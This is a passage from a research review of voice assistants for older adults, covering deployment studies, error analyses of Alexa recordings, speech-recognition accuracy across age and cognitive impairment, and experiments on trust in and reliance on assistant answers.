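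Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, tested ARC, an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o language model and led spoken sessions about memory, mood, exercise and social life. They analysed 473 sessions with 80 people aged 65 to 80. The sessions averaged six minutes and 19 turns.

The 80 people analysed produced 473 of a possible 480 sessions, but the study lasted only three days. The researchers scheduled two sessions a day, paid participants $6 to $8 for each day, and analysed only those who completed all three days. Even in that short time, 17 of the 98 people who enrolled dropped out or left part of the study unfinished. Nearly nine in ten participants had already used assistants based on language models. The results show that people like these can hold long spoken conversations with a machine and mostly like them, but not whether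 they would still do so unpaid in the third month.

The study also suggests that satisfaction can be a poor guide to quality. Participants rated the agent favourably, yet in the physical wellness sessions it delivered only about 54% of the evidence-based steps the researchers had designed it to cover. The conversations ran smoothly, and participants who did not know the plan had no way to notice the missing steps.

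Robin, an assistant that Zubatiy and colleagues are adding to Echo Dots in assisted living, is the deployment closest to what older people will soon have at home. It starts a conversation twice a day, at times the resident picks, and can mention the weather, reminders or that day's activities. The deployment is still at an early stage, and there are no figures yet on how use changes over time.

Robin also makes the usual counts harder to interpret. One resident asked, "Do I have to do anything or will it *just work?*" If she hears in the morning message that her exercise class has moved to three o'clock, and goes, the assistant has helped her without a single command. If she misses the message because she is in the shower, the log looks the same. Zubatiy and colleagues now interview participants every week and want to give more weight to what they say. Asking whether she got to the class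 would also be useful, because it would test whether the assistant helped her, not just how she felt about it.

### What small groups of volunteers can show

Most of this research involves few people, and most of them are healthy. Dino, Leinbach and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Speakers for Health and Well-Being of Older Adults*, reviewed 20 studies, 15 of which sampled healthy older adults. The most common sample size was 11 to 20 people.

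Small studies are good for finding out how something happens. One woman who forgets to set her reminders is enough to prove that a memory aid can fail because it relies on memory, and designers can act on that without knowing how many others have the same problem. By logging the same seven people over three weeks, researchers can also see how each person changes, which they can't do with a single survey.

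Home deployments this small give only rough estimates of how common a behavior is. All seven of Pradhan and colleagues' participants looked up information, but if only 65% of similar people would do so, there would still be a 5% chance that everyone in a random group of seven did. The result is therefore compatible with about a third of such people never using the speaker to look something up. In Georgia, 28 of 39 people kept their speakers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 83%, assuming the 39 were a random sample.

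The participants were volunteers, which probably matters more than how many there were, because people who dislike the idea of a listening device do not sign up to have one installed. Several studies also excluded people with signs of cognitive problems. Participants paid nothing for the device, had someone to set it up and often had a phone number to call when it stopped working. Keeping a free speaker that already works takes much less commitment than buying one, so retention in these studies is weak evidence of whether people would keep using a speaker they had to buy, set up and fix themselves.

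Public programmes could provide larger samples. Agencies in South Korea and New York State have given smart speakers or companion devices to many older people living alone. Their usage records would be valuable if the averages included everyone who received a device, even those who unplugged it, and if the agencies recorded why people stopped using it.

None of the deployments described here included a comparison group of younger adults with the same speaker. Music requests from the seven people in the three-week study fell from 100 a week to eight, but a group of students might have lost interest just as quickly.

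## Recorded conversations: misunderstandings and attempts to repair them

Most of the home studies relied on usage logs, which count repeats of a failed request as extra use. The logs also record requests as the smart speaker transcribed them, including any words it got wrong. Other failures appear only as "Unknown" or "Text not available", or are not logged at all. Pradhan and colleagues discarded entries containing only "Alexa", some of which may have been questions the device failed to pick up.

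### A month of sound recordings

Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, also recorded audio. They put Echo Dots in 15 American homes for four weeks. The 19 people living there were aged 66 to 94, and ten of them had never used a voice assistant. A light sensor detected the blue ring that shows Alexa is active and started a recorder, which ran until ten seconds after the ring went dark so that it also caught laughter, complaints and second attempts.

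The researchers matched the recordings to Amazon's logs and split them into 2,552 turns, each with one request and one response. They found an error in 632 turns, or 25%.

| What went wrong | Errors | Share of all errors | Fixed on the next try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right words, wrong idea of what the person wanted | 204 | 32% | 27% |
| Right words, but only a stock apology | 130 | 21% | 11% |
| Right words, but no response | 57 | 9% | 18% |
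| Right words, but a system fault | 15 | 2% | 27% |
| Speaker did not pick up the request | 69 | 11% | 36% |
| Speaker got some words wrong | 40 | 6% | 35% |
| Speaker picked up only part of the request | 29 | 5% | 28% |
| Speaker woke up uncalled or interrupted | 16 | 3% | 13% |
| Person used the wrong wake word, such as "Alexis" | 49 | 8% | 31% |
| Person did not finish the request | 23 | 4% | 57% |

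In nearly two thirds of the errors, Alexa recognized the words correctly but still failed. The distinction between the first two rows is unclear because the researchers counted some apologies as misunderstandings.

The 25% that Mahmood and colleagues call the true error rate is probably too low. The recorder started only when the smart speaker's blue ring lit up, so it missed any "Alexa" too quiet to wake the device. The researchers also did not check whether the answers were true, so a false answer to a correctly understood question would have counted as a success.

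Errors were more common for information questions than for simple requests. Alexa told people the time correctly all 46 times they asked. It failed on 17% of music requests and 43% of information questions, and on 24 of 43 questions about health. The overall error rate stayed between 20% and 30% throughout the four weeks, so practice did not noticeably help.

Reminders failed in 88 of 251 turns. In 69 of those, the person was trying to stop a reminder that was already ringing. A 73-year-old woman responded to a medicine reminder by saying she had taken her medicine, which was a reasonable answer, but Alexa apologised for not knowing that. She repeated it, then tried "cancel medicine", and finally silenced the reminder with "cancel the alert". She also asked "Did I take my medicine today?", which Alexa could not interpret either, although it could keep track of completed reminders.

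### One breakdown, turn by turn

A 66-year-old man in assisted living wanted to know about Joe Biden's parents. He first asked what Biden's "roots" were, and Alexa answered "Ireland". He objected that this was Biden's lineage and that he meant the mother and father, but Alexa did not pick this up. He then asked about "Joe Biden's family, his parents". The speech recogniser transcribed "Joe Biden's" as "virus", and Alexa read out a passage about Mayaro virus, which belongs to the family Togaviridae. He told Alexa it had done "a really good job at answering a question I did not ask you".

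His next attempt partly worked. Alexa listed Biden's children and siblings but named only one parent, Jean Biden, which is probably why he then asked whether she was a single mother. The speech recogniser got two small words wrong, and Alexa read out a dictionary definition of "single mother".

One man asked Alexa whether Biden had a father, and Alexa correctly named Joseph R. Biden Sr. Alexa missed his next question, about what the father did. When he asked about the father's education, Alexa described the son's. He reworded the question three times, and Alexa replied with an apology, the father's name again and details of the son's early career. Finally, he said explicitly that he was talking about the father and asked about the father's education again. Alexa replied, "Sorry, I don't know that one".

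Of the man's 13 remarks, the smart speaker missed three and its speech recogniser garbled two. Alexa also repeatedly confused the father with the son, so better speech recognition alone would not have fixed the conversation. From the log alone, a researcher would conclude that the man was an active user interested in viruses.

### How corrections lead to more errors

Because each failed correction counts as another error, Mahmood and colleagues also grouped every original problem with the attempts to fix it. There were 346 original problems. People let 108 of them go and tried to fix the other 238, making 446 attempts in all. Of these attempts, 160 worked and 286 failed:

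346 original problems + 286 failed corrections = 632 errors

Nearly half of the errors were therefore failed corrections. If every other turn was a new request, people made 2,106 new requests (2,552 turns − 446 corrections). About one in six of these failed at first, and about one in eleven never succeeded. These rates are still high for a household device, but lower than the rate of one error in every four turns.

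The first attempt at a correction worked 45% of the time, the second 30% and the third 34%. The easiest problems had already been solved by the later attempts, so the lower rates do not show that people got worse at explaining themselves. Most often they repeated the request, which helps if the smart speaker did not recognize the words but not if it cannot carry out the task. One woman compared rewording her questions to teaching English: "you have to say the same thing in 50 million ways".

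Alexa started the repair itself, for instance by asking for a missing detail, after only 29 of the 632 errors. These repairs succeeded more often than those started by people, though this was partly because an unfinished request is easy to complete.

People sometimes correct an assistant that has already understood them. One man asked for a "10-minute warning", and Alexa started a timer. His wife, talking over the reply, told him he had to say "timer". He asked again and Alexa started a second timer, so a log would show two successful requests.

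In about 80% of breakdowns, participants commented or tried again, which showed they had noticed a problem. In the rest, they may have missed the error or let it pass. A second person can help. *From Our Lab to Their Homes* (Mahmood and Huang, 2024) describes a couple in which one partner asked Alexa whether an actress had died and the other confirmed the answer from memory. But in 11 of the 15 homes, the participant lived alone.

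### Adding ChatGPT in the third week

At the start of the third week, Mahmood and colleagues added a skill (an app inside Alexa) that passed questions to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. Only four households used it, mostly around the day it was added. One man who didn't try it called it "too complicated, too cumbersome", because users had to open the skill before they could ask anything.

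Of 64 turns with the skill that connects ChatGPT to Alexa, 20 went wrong (31%), compared with 43% of ordinary information questions. People fixed 9 of those 20 errors (45%) on the next try, compared with 36 of 176 (20%) without the skill. This evidence is encouraging but weak. A gap in error rates this large would arise by chance nearly one time in ten even if the turns were independent, and the turns came from a handful of people who had chosen to use the skill. Most of the errors with the skill came from the connection between ChatGPT and Alexa, such as trouble leaving the skill, so a built-in language model might do better.

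One of these conversations contains both kinds of failure. The woman with the medicine reminder asked for help with falling asleep, got a list of suggestions and asked why the room should be dark. The skill gave a sensible answer. She then tried to end the conversation by saying "nothing else, thank you", and it apologised and said it didn't know about that. When she said "No, nothing", it began a reply about what to do if none of the suggestions had helped. The apology made the first failure obvious. The second reply was polite and on topic, but it answered a complaint she had not made. She recognised the mistake because she knew what she had meant, and she said "Alexa, stop".

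### High use in homes with mild cognitive impairment

Zubatiy and colleagues logged 9,328 interactions over ten-week periods with their 26 pairs, each made up of a person with mild cognitive impairment and a carer, or about five interactions a day per pair. The researchers originally measured success by comparing this rate across deployments. But the count included every failed command and every alarm or reminder triggered by an earlier command. They do not report how many interactions were failures.

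Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like hard work trying to talk to it*, studied medication reminders with seven pairs of participants for 20 weeks. At set times, a Google speaker asked whether the person had taken their medicine. Of 844 exchanges, 324 (38%) were breakdowns, meaning that the speaker's reply did not match what the person expected.

Two researchers sorted the breakdowns into four overlapping types. In 68% of them, the person expected the system to remember something, as when a carer asked whether her husband had taken his pills that morning. In 43%, the person wanted a reason, such as why the system was asking now. Another 39% involved stilted or puzzling language, and 21% involved a break in the flow of conversation. In one exchange, a man said he had probably taken his medicine but would check with his wife, and the system offered to set a reminder.

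Participants tried rewording, raising their voices and pointing out that the answer was in the pillbox. Many of these attempts failed because the system followed a fixed script and did not remember earlier exchanges. Carers often took over, and one said that talking to the speaker felt like "another thing I have to manage". Yet after the first four weeks, participants had given the system an average usability score of 85 out of 100. People can evidently rate a system highly and use it often even when many exchanges fail.

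The 38% is not an estimate for older adults in general, because someone whose memory is failing has more reason to ask "Did I take my heart pill today?", a question this system could never answer. The pairs came from a clinical programme, already knew how to use the speakers and had helped plan the reminders, which may have reduced other kinds of trouble. None of the participants in Mahmood and colleagues' study had reported memory problems. The two error rates also measure different things, because Mathur and colleagues counted any unmet expectation but excluded transcription errors when they cleaned the logs.

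### Do recognisers make more errors with older voices?

Researchers measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with a careful human one and count the words it replaced (S), dropped (D) or added (I), then divide by the number of words the person actually said (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

The recogniser transcribed "Joe Biden's" as "virus" in a nine-word request. It replaced one word and dropped another, which gives a word error rate of 22%. Leaving out two hesitations would give the same rate but do no harm.

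Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) report in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that studies consistently find recognisers do worse with children, but disagree on whether they do worse with older adults. In most of the earlier work summarised in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), recognisers did worse with older adults than with younger adults, but better than with children, though one study found no effect of age. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), recognisers generally made fewer errors with the older groups than with the youngest, but the age bands differed between sets of recordings.

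One reason for the disagreement is that many datasets contain few speakers. Herron and colleagues calculate that researchers need about 35 people in each group to reliably detect a gap of ten percentage points. The number rises with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a gap of five points takes about 140 people per group. They also suggest comparing results for 35-year-olds and 50-year-olds. Voices change little in middle age, so if a recogniser seems to do much better with the younger group, something other than age probably differs between the recordings.

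Under good conditions, recent speech recognisers can be very accurate with older English speakers. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on people aged 50 and over and found word error rates from 0.2% to 2.9%. For older Chinese speakers, the same systems' character error rates were 18.6% to 52.6%. The Chinese recordings came from conversations among very old people, so language may not be the only reason for the gap. Neither result shows how much age itself affects accuracy, because there were no matched younger speakers.

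Dementia makes a much clearer difference to how accurately speech is recognised. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) tested two of the smaller versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on recordings of 83 older people reading out Alexa commands. The average word error rate was about 12% for people with normal cognition, 14% for those with mild cognitive impairment and 32% for those with dementia. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, and age made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for cognitive group. The larger version of Whisper made fewer errors, especially for people with dementia. The gap between groups may be wider in ordinary speech, where people have to find their own words.

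Conversation is harder to transcribe than reading aloud, even when the speaker doesn't have dementia. In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), Whisper's error rate for older people talking to an AI system was 12%, about three times its rate for read speech. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) reports an error rate of 8.6% for a large Whisper model on older people's spontaneous speech. About half of those errors were dropped words, often hesitations, so they probably affected the meaning less than the rate suggests.

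### Voices, pauses and thin training data

Many voices become quieter, breathier and less steady with age. Cohn and colleagues found that low volume and uneven loudness both predicted speech recognition errors. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) measured error rates of 9% to 18% in German recordings and linked recognition difficulty to pauses and irregular articulation in people with cognitive impairment.

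Many assistants stop listening after a fixed silence, so a person who pauses to remember the name of a tablet may also have their question cut short. Tay and colleagues cut off English recordings partway through and found that the seven recognisers seriously altered or invented meaning in 6% to 12% of cases. They warn that software might complete "delete" as "delete all". The recordings were not specifically of older people, but people who pause more are more likely to be cut off.

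Longer phrasing gives the recogniser more chances to go wrong. If it gets each word wrong with probability w, independently of the others, the chance that it gets all n words right is

(1 − w)^n

If speech recognition gets 5% of words wrong, it transcribes a four-word command without errors 81% of the time and a 15-word question 46% of the time. Most single mistakes don't matter, and the extra words may help a language model work out the meaning. But a long question is more likely to lose the one word the answer depends on.

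Some accents also lead to more speech recognition errors. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) found average error rates of 15% for white speakers and 20% for African American speakers across four commercial systems. An older person with one of these accents may be misunderstood because of both age and accent.

Speech recognisers misunderstand older adults partly because there is little recorded speech from this group to train them on. For *Elderly-Contextual Data Augmentation via Speech Synthesis for Elderly ASR* (2026), researchers extracted just under 13 hours of English speech by people aged 70 and over from a public dataset, and 77% of the speakers were men. Developers train leading recognisers on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) describes how the shortage can sustain itself, because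 people use a system less when it recognises their speech poorly, and so provide less speech for training.

### From a refusal to a plausible answer

A language model can deal with many of the errors in the month of recordings. In 334 of the 632 errors (53%), Alexa transcribed the words correctly but misinterpreted the request or could only apologise. Language models handle loose phrasing well. Another 226 errors (36%) arose earlier, with the wake word, the microphone, the transcript or an unfinished sentence. A model can sometimes guess a missing or garbled word from the rest of the sentence, but it can't answer a question the device never picked up.

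This guessing also creates a new risk. Suppose a man asks when to take hydralazine, a blood pressure medicine, and the speech recogniser writes "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine that causes drowsiness. An older assistant would quite likely have apologised instead of answering. A language model can reply that many people take it at bedtime because it makes them sleepy. If the reply doesn't repeat the drug's name, he has no obvious reason to doubt it. The older assistants gave wrong answers too, but their mistakes could be easier to notice, as when a question about Joe Biden's parents produced an answer about Mayaro virus.

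An assistant that misunderstands people less often can therefore leave more misunderstandings unnoticed. With the older Alexa, people gave no sign of noticing about 20 of every 100 breakdowns. If a new assistant had 50 breakdowns where Alexa had 100, and people noticed only half of the 50, 25 would go unnoticed. The 50 breakdowns and the half noticed are invented figures, and the result depends on them, so researchers need to measure both.

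The studies described here measure only parts of this. Tay and colleagues show that speech recognisers can transcribe words that nobody said, but they did not test how the faulty transcripts affect an assistant's answers. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) does measure answers, using two commercial systems that take in speech and reply aloud. Their accuracy on spoken questions differed by 3.2 and 2.5 percentage points between voices of different age bands. However, accuracy alone does not distinguish a refusal from a convincing answer to the wrong question, and the voices appear to be synthetic. Synthetic voices can hide problems. In Tay and colleagues' tests, a large Whisper model got 3.7% of words wrong with synthetic children's voices and 21.7% with real ones.

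Zubatiy and colleagues list made-up content among the breakdowns they now see with newer assistants in homes, but do not report how often it occurs. One resident, a former English teacher, said their assistant Robin discussed her book like "a student who used SparkNotes" (a series of study guides), which she could tell because she knew the book.

Better logging will not easily reveal when an assistant gives a plausible answer to a question the person didn't ask. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses repeated rewording and requests for clarification as signs of difficulty in chatbot conversations, but people who receive a believable answer have no reason to do either. Researchers need the original audio to catch these errors. They could play the same recorded questions from older and younger speakers to both generations of assistant, then have listeners compare each reply with the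 question asked. The listeners would classify each reply as correct, a refusal, obviously off topic or a plausible answer to a different question. Researchers could then play the replies to the speakers to see how many of the plausible wrong answers they notice.

An assistant could also prevent some of these errors by repeating the crucial word before it answers, as in "Hydroxyzine, the antihistamine?" The extra turn would be tiresome for every song but reasonable for a medicine. This check works only if the user hears the difference between two similar names. Cohn and colleagues suggest that people with cognitive impairment, or carers they authorise, could later review doubtful transcripts alongside the recordings. This would spare the user a long repair during the conversation and help the system adapt to their voice, but they might act on the answer before it is corrected.

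## Experiments on what makes an answer seem trustworthy

To find out what makes an answer believable, researchers give different people the same facts and change how an assistant presents them, for instance by adding a voice. If people's trust ratings differ by more than chance, the presentation must be the reason. Most of these experiments measure trust with a questionnaire and do not record whether people rely on the answers.

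### Twenty correct answers, four age groups

Cohn and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of age groups, with 1,485 American participants aged 18 to 77. Their data are a subset of a 2,165-person experiment that Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) first reported in *Believing Anthropomorphism*.

Each participant clicked a button to put 20 ready-made questions to a simulated assistant, four each on medicines, health, careers, travel and cooking. One question was whether to take Topamax, a drug for epilepsy and migraine, while already taking Tylenol. According to the answer, no interactions had been reported, but some might still exist, and the user should ask a healthcare provider.

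The researchers randomly assigned people either to read the answers or to read them while a synthetic female voice spoke them aloud. They also randomly varied whether the answers began with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". After each answer, participants rated its accuracy and how risky it would be if it were wrong, and said whether they would check it with another source. At the end, they rated the system as a whole.

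| What people rated | Differences by age (odds ratios in brackets) |
|---|---|
| Overall trustworthiness | Lower at 18–26 (0.64), higher at 43–57 (1.24), no clear difference from average at 27–42 or 58–77 |
| Honesty, lack of bias, knowledge and good intentions, added together | Slightly higher with age |
| Accuracy of each answer | Lower at 18–26 (0.76) and 58–77 (0.80), higher at 27–42 (1.38) and 43–57 (1.20) |
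| Risk if the answer were wrong | No difference |
| Would check another source | More likely with age for medicines (1.40) and health (1.15), less likely for cooking (0.76), travel (0.89) and careers (0.91) |

The odds ratios for trustworthiness and accuracy compare each group with the average of all four. The odds ratios for checking show the change in odds per standard deviation of age, about 17 years in this sample.

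An odds ratio of 0.64 is a moderate difference. If 70% of an average group chose one of the two most trusting answers, about 60% of the youngest group would. The youngest group pulls the average down, so the oldest group can be close to average and still more trusting than people in their early twenties. Together, the three older groups had about 1.8 times the youngest group's odds of giving a higher rating. But trust did not keep rising with age among the older groups, and only the group aged 43 to 57 was clearly above average.

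The combined score rose steadily with age, but only slightly. Participants marked four statements about the system as true or false, and the number they marked as true rose by 0.06 for each standard deviation of age. That is a difference of about a fifth of one statement between the ages of 20 and 75.

The four statements also do not measure a single attitude. Researchers check this with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher the more closely the answers to different items go together. For k items with an average correlation of r, it is approximately

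α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Cronbach's alpha for the four items was 0.47, below the 0.7 that researchers usually want, which means the average correlation between items was about 0.18. For example, people who called the system honest were not much more likely than others to call it unbiased. When each item was analyzed separately, only responses to the statements about honesty and bias varied with age, and neither difference was still significant after adjusting for education, race, ethnicity and gender.

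The oldest participants, however, gave the answers low accuracy ratings, as did the youngest. As far as the researchers knew, all 20 answers were correct, so these low ratings show excess doubt, not sharper judgment. The oldest group also found the system slightly more human-like than average, but this evidently did not make them believe the answers more.

The results on checking are the most useful for understanding older people, and they remained after the same adjustment. A 70-year-old would have about 2.4 times a 25-year-old's odds of giving a more cautious answer about checking medical information on a drug, but half the odds for cooking information. Cohn and colleagues suggest that older people see more at stake in health questions because they have more illnesses and take more medicines. Long experience of cooking could explain the lower odds for cooking, since people who already know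 how long to boil an egg don't need to look it up.

Older participants were more cautious than younger ones about medicines but less cautious about recipes. Neither the combined score, which suggests that older people trust AI more, nor the accuracy ratings, which suggest that they trust it less, shows a general tendency.

Participants in the experiment did not need the answers, could not choose the questions or ask a follow-up, and could say "yes, I would check" without any effort. They were members of an online survey panel, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than many people their age. Judging by the birth years the researchers use to define the generations, the data are from about 2023, when chatbots were new to most people, so the youngest group may feel differently now.

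Most or all of the researchers work for Google, which sells assistants of this kind. Google also keeps the data private, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis without its permission. The company lists the study as *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The journal version rightly leaves "calibration" out of the title, because measuring calibration requires some wrong answers, to see whether trust falls when accuracy does.

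### What a voice and the word "I" add

People rated answers as slightly more accurate when they heard them as well as read them, with a published odds ratio of 1.12. Under the usual coding for such models, that figure compares text with speech to the midpoint between the two conditions, so the odds ratio between text with speech and text alone is about 1.25 (1.12 squared). If 70% of people who only read an answer rated it mostly or completely accurate, about 75% of those who also heard it would.

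The voice had a similar effect at all ages. Older people are less able to recognise AI speech as artificial, according to *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function Is Associated with an Age-Related Reduction in AI Speech Recognition*, but this may not have affected the result because everyone in the experiment knew that a machine was answering. Participants could also read the text, so the result may not apply to a smart speaker without a screen.

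In the full sample of 2,165, the voice did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be or whether they intended to check. It did make the system seem more human-like, and people who found it more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy. These results do not settle whether human-likeness creates trust. If it does, the voice should have raised overall trust, but only by an odds ratio of about 1.2, which the experiment could have missed.

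*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes a similar split. Giving systems human-like features had mixed effects on trust, and several experiments found no effect or found one only under certain conditions. But in a study of people who already used a virtual assistant, those who saw it as more human-like also had more faith in its integrity. This may only be because satisfied users rate their assistant highly on everything.

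Starting an answer with "I" instead of "the system" made no overall difference to trust. In the full sample, it made answers about medicines seem more accurate and less risky, but had the opposite effect on answers about careers. The later analysis by age found no effect of "I". People may have stopped noticing an opening phrase they saw 20 times. There is better evidence that a voice affects trust, and Cohn and colleagues recommended in 2024 that developers use a voice only when the model is likely to be right.

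### Polite explanations and evidence people could check

An assistant that gives reminders and warnings may also have to explain them. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) tested which explanations older people prefer. They recruited 140 Americans online, with an average age of 66. Some were under 65, and most had used voice assistants before.

Participants watched illustrated stories with sound about Arthur, an older person living alone, and a fictional assistant called Robin. (Zubatiy and colleagues are testing an assistant of the same name in assisted living.) In each story, Robin gave Arthur either a routine reminder or an emergency alert, such as a fire hazard warning, and then explained why. The explanation cited either something Arthur had told Robin earlier or what sensors were detecting in the home. Everyone saw both kinds of evidence in both situations,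 16 stories in all.

Each participant heard only one of four personalities (agreeable, disagreeable, outgoing or reserved), and the facts were the same in all four. When a sensor showed that the bin was full, the agreeable Robin added that a reminder "might be helpful", while the disagreeable one said "Take it out now."

The agreeable Robin got higher ratings than the disagreeable one for empathy, likeability, trust, reliance, satisfaction with the explanation and willingness to adopt it, but not for intelligence. The effect on trust was moderate. Leaving out ties, a randomly chosen person who heard the agreeable version would give a higher trust rating than one who heard the disagreeable version about two times in three. Ratings of the outgoing and reserved versions did not differ overall.

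Evidence from sensors made a difference only in emergencies, where it raised trust by 0.25 points and satisfaction by 0.39 points on five-point scales, compared with evidence from earlier conversations. Averaged over both situations, trust in the reserved Robin was 0.31 points higher with sensor evidence, while trust in the outgoing Robin barely changed.

The experiment cannot show whether the preferred explanations helped participants judge if Robin was right. Robin had believable grounds for acting in every story, so there were no false alarms that a good explanation could have helped them spot. The experiment also measured "reliance" only by asking participants what they thought they would do.

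The polite and blunt versions cited the same facts, so politeness added no information about whether an alert was correct. People liked the politeness, but it may carry a risk. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that people agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when its style was warm. However, participants called the disagreeable Robin "rude" and "condescending", and there was no neutral version for comparison. The gap in trust could therefore come entirely from people's dislike of rudeness, in which case making an already polite assistant warmer would not increase trust.

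Sensor evidence has more potential to help people judge an answer, because Arthur can go and look in the bin. Checking an explanation based on something he said last month depends on his memory as well as the system's records. One participant preferred explanations with "verifiable data input". But participants could not look in Arthur's bin, and a broken sensor would have led to the same explanation, so their ratings show only that they liked evidence that sounded checkable.

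A follow-up could include false alarms that careful listeners could catch. For example, Robin might say that the kitchen sensor had just detected Arthur cooking, when the story showed he had been out all morning. If sensor evidence helps people judge, more of them should notice the mistake than when Robin cites an old conversation, and fewer should if the evidence only reassures them.

### Formality and the belief that a machine is speaking

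Older people may like an assistant better for its style without trusting it more. In *Like My Aunt Dorothy*, Chin, Desai and colleagues (2023) invited 34 people aged 50 to 64 and 24 aged 65 to 80 to a simulated home, where a smart speaker guided them through tablet games for about an hour. A hidden researcher chose the speaker's replies from a script. The formal version referred to itself as RAVA and said it was "pleased to make your acquaintance", while the informal version said "I am excited to meet you".

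Neither the participants' age nor the assistant's formality had a significant effect on trust. The over-65s were more willing to keep using the informal version, whereas the younger group had no preference. The older participants also tended to compare the informal assistant with friends and relatives, and the formal one with professionals such as librarians and teachers. Across both age groups, trust was almost unrelated to willingness to keep using the assistant (a correlation of 0.13), so researchers could learn little about trust by measuring only willingness.

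The lack of an effect on trust is weak evidence, because only 12 people over 65 heard each version. The contrast in formality was also mild. When 145 other people rated recordings from 1 (informal) to 7 (formal), the informal version averaged 3.99, near the middle of the scale.

People may also respond differently if they believe a machine is speaking. *The impact of perceived human and computer interaction on collaborative learning* (Crompton, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which older adults followed spoken directions to place abstract picture cards on a grid. A computer played all the directions, but participants believed a person was giving half of them. When they thought the directions came from a computer, they made more mistakes, changed their answers more often and remembered less an hour later.

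This is one of the few results about what older people did rather than how they rated an assistant. They may have changed their answers because they doubted a machine's directions, or because the synthetic voice used for the "computer" was harder to follow than the natural voice used for the "person".

### Do displayed sources help or only reassure?

Links to sources let people check an answer, but they can raise trust even if nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with accurate ones, so at least some of them noticed that the sources did not fit.

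People who checked the citations tended to trust the answers less, and links increased trust most among people who never opened them. Checking may have raised doubts, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. The experiment was not about older adults.

*Measuring Users' Trust in VIA Responses* (Kang and Rau, 2025) compared trust in voice assistant answers among 100 people aged 66 to 79, 100 adults aged 22 to 59 and 100 children. The answers combined pictures, text and links in seven ways. The adults under 60 generally had high trust in them.

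### Why findings on age conflict

Different age bands can explain why Kang and Rau found high trust among adults under 60 while Cohn and colleagues found low trust in their youngest group. Kang and Rau's under-60 group ran from 22 to 59, and people across most of that range gave above-average accuracy ratings in Cohn and colleagues' American experiment. Combining them into one group hides the lower trust of a minority in their early twenties.

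In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to rate chatbot advice on complaints such as chest pain and heartburn. They found no link between age and trust.

| Source | Ages compared | What people rated | Result for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues | Four groups, 18–77 | A simulated assistant | Lowest at 18–26 |
| Chin and colleagues | 50–64 and 65–80 | An assistant they had talked to | No significant difference |
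| Denecke and Gabarron | Five groups, 18–24 to 55+ | Medical advice in written scenarios | No significant link |
| Tamura and colleagues | Students and people aged 65+ | AI in general | No significant difference |
| Wójcik and colleagues | 18–24 to 65+ | AI in general | Steep fall with age |

Some of these studies had little chance of finding a difference among older people. Denecke and Gabarron set out to recruit people aged 18 to 65, and only 19 of the 115 were 55 or over. Their estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.2 points between the youngest and oldest groups, on a seven-point scale. This rules out a decline as steep as the one in Poland, but it is very weak evidence about people over 65. The accuracy of the advice mattered far more than age, making a difference of two points.

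Some studies were about a different kind of trust. Cohn and colleagues list earlier work in which younger people were more trusting, including a study of chatbots that store personal data.

Even within one study, results can change with the subject and stakes of the question. In the randomised trial *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, people aged 45 and over who received no training were more willing than younger people to ask ChatGPT lower-risk health questions (average ratings of 4.10 and 3.65), but there was no age difference for higher-risk questions. A study that asked only about minor complaints would therefore make older people seem more trusting than one that asked about chest pain.

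Experience with AI is a less convincing explanation. Cohn and colleagues suggest that young people are wary because they know more about AI's mistakes. In the Michigan poll of Americans over 50, however, people who had used AI were about twice as likely to trust it as those who had not. Experience might affect trust differently at different ages, but Cohn and colleagues could not test this because they did not measure their participants' experience.

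Age differences may also appear only when a system is wrong, so studies that test only correct answers could miss them. In a study of self-driving cars that Cohn and colleagues summarise, younger and older people had similar trust overall, but younger people's trust fell more when the car failed. Similarly, in research on health websites, older and younger adults gave credible pages the same ratings, but older adults rated poor pages as more credible than younger adults did.

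## Experiments on accepting and checking answers

To measure reliance, researchers have to give people both right and wrong answers and record how they respond to each. If all the answers were wrong, someone who rejected everything would appear to judge them well.

### Measuring reliance

Two rates describe the result:

overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

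In an invented example, an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Ann accepts every answer, so her overreliance is 100% (20 ÷ 20) and her underreliance is zero. Bill accepts 72 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, so his overreliance is 40% (8 ÷ 20) and his underreliance is 10% (8 ÷ 80). Ann makes 20 mistakes and Bill makes 16.

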